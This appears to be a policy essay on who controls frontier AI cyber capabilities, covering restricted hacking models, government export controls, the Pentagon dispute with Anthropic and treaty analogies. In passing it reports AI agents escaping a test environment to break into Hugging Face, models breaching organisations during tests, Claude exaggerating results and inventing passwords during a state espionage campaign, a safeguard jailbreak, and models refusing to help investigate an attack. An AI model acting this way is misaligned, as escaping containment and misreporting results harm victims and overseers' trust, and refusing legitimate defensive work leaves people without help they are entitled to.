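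The named launch partners include no governments and only one bank, JPMorganChase. A health ministry that wanted its hospitals' software checked could ask to join, but Anthropic did not have to accept. States had spent two decades building teams to find and exploit zero-days, and they chose which allies to share the results with. Anthropic made a similar choice, largely on its own criteria, about a capability it had produced as a side effect of making a model better at programming.

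It is less certain how close the model comes to a state's offensive programme. The best outside evidence is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated corporate network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

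In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which Anthropic had changed without renaming. The newer version scored 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that had planned its defences around the April figure would have been out of date within weeks.

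Both simulated networks were easy targets in some respects, because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with network access. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. A state programme also has things the model lacks, such as agents who can enter buildings, years of covert access to foreign networks, and people who decide which targets are worth attacking. The model does replace much of the scarce technical labour in such a programme.

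Anthropic has kept its strongest cyber models restricted since then. The US government can also stop access: it suspended the successor model, Mythos 5, with an export-control directive and later approved its return for a set of American organisations. By November 2026 the current version was Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a product for general customers that has safeguards to block or limit dangerous work. Anthropic can therefore distribute the model widely while using settings it controls to restrict what customers can do with it, which no state cyber command can do with a weapon.

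### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar decision a few months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model crosses that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

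On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. During testing, Astra had found two zero-days and used them to attack the test system, and OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Under the release plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), ordinary customers would get the model with stronger safeguards. Advanced cyber work would be open at first only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

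Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI chose the testers, including its home government, and declined to name the companies. Other governments could not find out whether their own infrastructure companies were among them.

Outside testing supports the claim that Astra was a large step up, though the independence of that testing is debatable. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

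Restricting a model has drawbacks, including for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. Unlike people whose software has a zero-day that a government is keeping secret, the organisations left out at least know what is being withheld from them.

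### A state-linked group as a customer

State hackers have also used companies' models without the companies' consent. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. In a report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

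Over about ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. The group never had a copy of Claude, so closing the accounts ended its access to the capability. The NSA could not cut off access to EternalBlue in this way after the leak.

The account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which sells security products and benefits from a reputation for vigilance. Outside researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence they could check, and China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Anthropic also admitted, against its own interest, that some intrusions had succeeded before it acted, and that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

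If the attribution is right, a state with one of the world's largest hacking programmes found a foreign company's model useful enough to risk exposure. As with spyware, the customer chose the targets, but here the company also ran the model and could withdraw access. A group that expects to be cut off has a reason to look for a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Intrusions that no state ordered

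In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that can use software and take a series of actions by themselves. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in a short investigation published in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

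OpenAI had turned off its public products' safeguards, as it does for this kind of test, and later said they would probably have prevented the attack. Forlini reports that the company learned of the intrusion a week after it happened. It then paused some training and tightened the isolation of its test systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

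These cases fit poorly into the eleven UN norms, which cover what states do and what they knowingly allow. No state carried out the July attack, and there is no sign that the US government knew of it while it was happening. The attack also differs from one by a criminal or a contractor, who would have intended to break in somewhere.

OpenAI's test also complicates the claim that companies hold the capability. OpenAI built the agents, decided to run the test and could have stopped it at any time, but for a week it did not know there was anything to stop. A government that relies on developers to control their models depends on the developers' monitoring as much as on their good intentions.

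Hugging Face had trouble getting help from American models during the incident. Anthropic's models refused because investigating an attack looked too much like carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight Chinese model, which it could run without anyone's permission.

### How long a company can keep its lead

Companies do not keep these capabilities to themselves for long, which weakens the case for private control. Mythos Preview was one company's secret in March 2026. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, while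 Anthropic was still vetting its customers. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protection against misuse.

Open-weight models matter more here than a second closed model would, because their makers cannot withdraw them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its index, which combines results from many tests. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, two Chinese open-weight models lag by an estimated four to seven months.

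Anthropic's disclosure policy allows at most 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details. The head start that Project Glasswing gives defenders may therefore last only about as long as it takes to handle one round of bug reports, and many system owners install patches late, as many did before the WannaCry attack.

The gap in ability may still be large. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, a model four months behind would handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind would handle tasks about a third as long. These figures are rough, and the trend is uncertain. AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the trend predicted. If progress has sped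 up, the same lag would mean a larger gap in ability.

Which kind of gap matters depends on the rule a government wants to enforce. If the rule is meant to keep criminals from getting a particular capability, such as taking over a small, undefended company network, the best model's lead is irrelevant once an open-weight model has that capability. A company's restraint delays criminals' access by some months, and it is up to defenders to use that time. A rule about the newest and most dangerous capabilities would still apply to a handful of companies, because they develop those capabilities first each time.

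Averages can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers sometimes train for the popular tests, and a model that does well on them may do worse on long, messy tasks. Running a large open-weight model at the scale a serious attack requires also takes many chips, although a well-funded ransomware group could rent them.

The short lead is a strong argument against relying on corporate restraint for very long, but a weaker one for seeing states as the real holders of the capability. When Anthropic's lead shrinks, the capability passes first to other companies and then to everyone who can download and run the model weights. Governments gain access when everyone else does, including the groups they want to stop. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and each can stop with its next model.

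### Are Chinese developers private holders?

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the argument about private control depends heavily on what kind of companies they are. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have shareholders and compete for customers, much like their American rivals. No Chinese government laboratory is known to have trained a better model than theirs.

AI companies' funding and origins are partly public. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to figures Quartz cites from the Stanford report. But Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Chinese state bodies also hold small special stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. Z.ai began at Tsinghua, a state university that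 contributed to four of the notable models of 2025.

The bigger difference is who decides how the capability is used. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. The rules only encourage reports about flaws in other companies' products, so they might not cover most of what a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would find. Even so, it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer setting up its own version of Project Glasswing, with members it chose, against the government's wishes. Beijing might be able to apply an agreement to its developers faster than Washington could, although neither government has had to do so.

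Chinese companies also have less control over what they can build. American export controls keep the best AI chips from them, which Pilz and colleagues expect to raise the cost and limit the number of large Chinese machines. The US government therefore has some leverage over Chinese developers that their own government cannot quickly remove.

The Chinese government also cannot control weights that Chinese developers have already published. It could order them to keep the next model closed, but the models on other people's computers, including the one Hugging Face used in July, would keep working.

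## What governments can make AI companies do

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic then switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. It still had the weights, rented computers and staff to keep both models running, but it did not have final authority over whether they ran.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that developers control frontier AI only while their home state allows it. But the same government had spent months trying and failing to make the same company drop two conditions from a military contract. Governments have several legal tools for dealing with developers, most of which work better for stopping a company from doing something than for making it do something.

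### Export controls, from chips to models

The US Commerce Department can forbid exports of goods and technology on national security grounds. Its controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022 and also bind foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology, such as TSMC. Most other governments lack this kind of power, though the Dutch and Japanese governments have it because their companies make machines that chip factories need.

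Chip controls do not regulate what an American developer builds or releases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes changing that by letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. He thinks this is practical because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

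Export controls last only as long as governments are willing to enforce them. Chesterman writes that the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. In December 2025, President Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

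Six months later, his Commerce Department applied export law to two named models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The department's letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Blocking only foreign nationals would have required Anthropic to establish the nationality of every user, including people who reached Claude through another company's software, so it suspended access for everyone.

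The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had been on sale for three days. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the partner that found the jailbreak, which was said to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had shared its evidence with the company only verbally.

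On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. They also report doubts about whether export law authorises this kind of order. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of challenging the order in court.

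The directive also changed the behaviour of a competitor that had received no such letter. At the White House's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the administration had approved. The company complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

Other governments had no part in the decision. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to Britain's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, which might help in the long run but could not restore access to Fable 5.

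### Market access in Europe and reporting laws in the United States

The European Union has few frontier developers but a large market, and the AI Act, its main law on AI, applies to any company that sells there. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

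The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are broader than any the US government has over a model's release. The Commission must follow set procedures when it uses them, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. But the powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to tell how far the Commission would go against an American company that the US government wanted to protect.

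A developer can also leave the European market. It would lose that revenue, but it could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere. Market access therefore gives governments good leverage over products but weaker leverage over development, particularly of models that a company keeps for its own staff.

The United States has no federal licensing law for AI models. California and New York have passed narrower laws that mostly require large developers to disclose information. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a risk few other laws cover. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.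 New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

Neither state requires companies to get its approval before a release. Both laws could still matter a great deal, because regulators have to know about an incident before they can act on it. But President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI, and a federal law could override both state laws.

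### The Pentagon and Claude

A government is also a customer and can put conditions in its contracts. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude began to be used on classified networks. Anthropic kept two limits on military use, prohibiting mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy.

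Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". His department also worried about ordinary work, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that draws on the court record. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work, but kept the two limits. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad then made officials less confident that the model would perform when they needed it.

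Talks broke down in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so in March, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Congress had written the relevant laws mainly with tampered or hostile equipment in mind, whereas Anthropic was an American company that had stated its restrictions openly.

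The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the statute that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She suspended the designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

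The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader law, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech.

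Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. The majority's reading is broad, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Judge Lin's ruling also remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

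Each side had less leverage than it might have hoped. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and turn to other suppliers, but it did not get Claude without the two limits, as it had asked. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the military's business, which it could afford. It was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

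Anthropic's technical lead also made it harder to isolate, because parts of the government wanted its newest model, Mythos. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* (2026) reports that the NSA and other parts of the government continued to work with the company while Hegseth was removing it from military workflows. The administration wanted more agencies to have Mythos so that they could check their networks for flaws. In April, Amodei discussed the model at a meeting with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

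### Emergency powers and nationalisation

During the February talks, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. The Act lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work, and the first Trump administration used it for ventilators in 2020. Amodei objected that the Pentagon was threatening to call Claude both a security risk and essential to security.

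The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. Requiring a developer to retrain a model, or to sell it on terms it offers nobody else, is a much larger demand than requiring a factory to deliver its usual ventilators to the government first. The developer's engineers would also have to do the work, and a court order cannot make them do it well.

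The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to get information from AI companies. In 2023 President Biden relied on it in an executive order that required companies to report on the largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The strongest measure a government could take is to nationalise a company. The US government ran the railways during the First World War, with authority from Congress. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without such authority, the Supreme Court made him give them back. A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would therefore probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. At Anthropic's valuation, compensation would cost about as much as a year of US defence spending.

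A state can also take a stake in a company, as the US government did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. A small stake gives the government a return on its money and may make the company more receptive to it, but it does not give officials the right to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

### What government testers can see and stop

Officials rely on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to similar arrangements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on the companies' consent. Testers normally query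 a model on the developer's machines, sometimes with the safeguards turned off, and do not receive a copy of the weights.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, agencies had 60 days to design a framework for testing the most capable models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains how this is supposed to work:

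1. A developer chooses to submit a model.
2. Agencies measure its cyber abilities with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's AI safety order does not let testers stop a model's release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An early draft would have made the scheme compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026), and a later one gave the government 90 days of access. Trump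 called off a signing in May because he feared the order would hurt American companies in their competition with China.

Voluntary participation may be hard to refuse in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". The order lists no criteria for choosing partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the omission against companies they were in conflict with. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to stop a model that was already on sale.

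Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let the US government and Britain's institute test the model's safeguards. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours testing, and nobody found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The government suspended the model anyway, after Amazon reported finding a way past the safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier tests missed something important or officials overreacted to something minor.

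OpenAI has called for stronger powers, including compulsory testing by CAISI of the most powerful models. The Decoder attributes this position to both real safety concerns and business interests. Large companies can afford a mandatory review more easily than small ones, and the requirement could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market.

Testing before release also misses harm that happens earlier, such as the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. In October 2026 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the task force will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

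Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton said that developers are responsible when their products break into websites, and that officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected. But for now, the administration's approach builds on companies' voluntary promises, including those in the White House Accord of September 2026.

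### How China directs its developers

The Chinese government has something close to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public in China that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and make sure the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate list that it should not answer. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 346 services. The rules are aimed mainly at political content, and they exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China.

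Officials also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market and to cancel their orders. No American law required this. Beijing wanted companies to use domestic chips, even if that meant giving up better-supported hardware.

Such pressure can backfire. According to another *Financial Times* report, from August 2025, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei. The training runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model. Officials had enough influence to change the company's plans but apparently misjudged what the chips could do.

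The Chinese state can punish companies severely. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In 2022, they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data rules. AI executives who remember these cases will probably follow an official's advice without a formal order.

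This is good evidence that Beijing can direct Chinese developers on political speech, equipment and finance, but weaker evidence about safety, because the government's known interventions have mostly served other goals. The government can make a model avoid questions about Tiananmen Square, but it may not know how to tell whether the model can break into a power grid.

### Technopolar or not?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, which governments do not fully control. He opened with Facebook's and Twitter's decisions to suspend Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, without waiting for any government to act. Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, replied the same year that companies have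 no territory or armies, and that states can tax, regulate or break them up.

Anthropic's response to the June letter supports Walt, since one of the world's most valuable private companies obeyed within hours and then negotiated. But the decisions that came before the letter support Bremmer better. No government had asked for a model with Mythos's abilities. American officials changed their policy after Anthropic built one, and the main result was an order that asked companies to cooperate.

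Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. He compares AI companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century had its own army and, by his account, controlled half of global trade. He accepts that today's companies lack that economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison can also support the view that states can take power back from companies, because the British government took over the East India Company's territories and army in 1858.

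In his 2026 essay, Chesterman argues that states remain powerful, but their authority no longer matches where people make the important decisions. Officials can cut off a company's chip supply or fine it, but its managers choose what to build, how fast, and which safeguards to add. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that companies have escaped the state or the claim that nothing has changed.

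More legal power would remove only some causes of the mismatch. The US government had the power to control model weights in 2025 and chose not to use it. States outside the EU have been wary of regulating AI because they fear losing a competitive advantage, as Chesterman notes, and large parts of the economy now depend on the companies' success. A new statute would do little if the next president had the same fears.

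In other cases officials were willing to act but knew too little. They had tested Fable 5 and still learned of the jailbreak from a company. They could not have stopped the July intrusion, which OpenAI also missed at first. Requiring companies to report incidents would help more with cases like the jailbreak than with cases like the intrusion. Officials also need staff who can judge technical claims when Amazon and Anthropic disagree.

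Some people expect the state to solve these problems by taking over AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies, and that AI companies might end up working with the Pentagon as large defence contractors do. Officials inside such a project would know much more about the models, but fewer outsiders would be able to check their work. The dispute over Claude is a reason to worry about that, since the government wanted fewer limits than the company did.

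Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier training runs at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by technology companies or one state. Members would join partly for access to advanced chips. The plan depends on frontier training remaining so expensive that few others can do it, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if cheaper methods worked.

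It also depends on allies trusting Washington. The June directive applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, so British customers lost Fable 5 even though Britain's institute had helped test it. Before paying for a share of a joint project, an ally would probably want a guarantee that Commerce could not cut off its access by letter.

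## How an agreement between states reaches a private company

The US government suspended Fable 5 for reasons of its own, but it could use the same powers to keep a promise to other governments. Most international rules on AI would need a home state to do something of the kind, because companies are generally not parties to treaties. Investment treaties let companies sue states, but a company's duties normally come from national law. Before a rule agreed abroad can change what a developer does, five things have to happen:

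1. States agree on the rule.
2. The company's home state accepts the duty.
3. Domestic law binds the company.
4. Someone checks what the company does.
5. A breach has a consequence for the company, its home state or both.

A promise by states to restrain themselves needs less:

| Step | A norm that states do not attack hospitals | A rule that developers test models before release |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | States with cyber units | States with frontier developers, at least |
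| Acceptance by the home state | Each state accepts for its own forces | The United States and China accept for their companies |
| Domestic law | Mostly unnecessary, because an order to soldiers and spies is enough | A statute, a licence or an export control |
| Checking | Victims, security firms and other states, after an attack | Testers with access to an unreleased model |
| Consequence | Protests, sanctions and indictments | A fine or ban for the company, and pressure on the state |

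The cyber norm's shorter chain has not made it effective. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and Russian military hackers kept operating afterwards. But a government that breaks this norm has usually chosen to, whereas a government that intends to keep its promise under an AI rule can still fail because its legislature passes no law or a company hides a test result.

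### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts often rely on them, although they are not a treaty. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army or spy agencies. Article 8 also covers the conduct of private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state.

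A state's control over a private group is hard to prove. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Owning part of a company does not prove control by itself, so the small stakes that Chinese state bodies hold in Alibaba's subsidiaries are not enough to make China responsible for Alibaba's conduct.

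If a Chinese ministry paid the hacking contractor i-Soon to break into a particular network, the break-in would count as China's own act. But a developer that trains and sells a model for commercial reasons is not acting for a government, even if officials tested the model first.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Nothing public suggests that a US official instructed or directed the agents, so Article 8 would not make the United States responsible for the intrusion.

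Australia could instead complain that the United States had failed in due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the classic case, British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice did not decide who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

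In an older dispute, a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border onto farmland in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay compensation and, in 1941, set limits on how the plant could operate. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the source of the smoke was obvious.

The UN cyber norm on territory is weaker, because it covers only internationally wrongful acts that a state knowingly allows. The UN experts said in 2021 that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. Strictly, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act, so the norm may not cover an intrusion by a company's software. States also disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is binding or voluntary.

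Even a binding duty of due diligence would not settle exactly what a state must require of developers. Courts usually consider due diligence after harm has occurred and ask what was reasonable at the time. A home state might satisfy them with a reporting law, or with voluntary testing that it took seriously. Governments that want every developer to pass a particular test before release would have to agree on that test and write it into law.

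### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can reach a private company. It lists by name chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient in some inks and dyes and also a raw material for mustard gas. A factory that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must report the amount to its government, which passes the figure to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If the factory makes more than 10 tonnes, the OPCW can send inspectors with as little as 48 hours' notice. They may stay for up to four days, examine records and equipment, and take samples.

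A company's duty to admit OPCW inspectors comes from domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, punish violations, and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. A company that refuses inspectors can face penalties at home. If a state does not comply, the other members can suspend its rights or take the matter to the UN Security Council.

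Domestic law caused the longest delay in the United States. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach American industrial plants until 2000. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

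Chemical companies had good reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not sell nerve gas and did not want customers to associate them with it. American manufacturers also wanted to protect their exports, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with states that have not joined. They advised on the inspection rules, hosted trial inspections and lobbied for ratification. Their governments were already moving away from chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

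A similar trade penalty could apply to AI. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to check national regulation, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. Governments and companies would then have a commercial reason to accept inspection.

The other conditions are harder to reproduce for AI. A chemical company can stop making nerve gas and still make ink, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from the same improvements that made it a better programmer. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and compare the result with a list. To inspect an AI model, they would have to measure what it can do, using tests that soon become outdated, and its maker may change it every few weeks.

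The Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failures since 1997 have involved governments. International investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining, and Britain blamed Russia for the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. Private companies have been easier to bring into compliance, perhaps because they had little to gain from cheating. AI developers competing to release the best model might have more to gain from cheating on an agreement.

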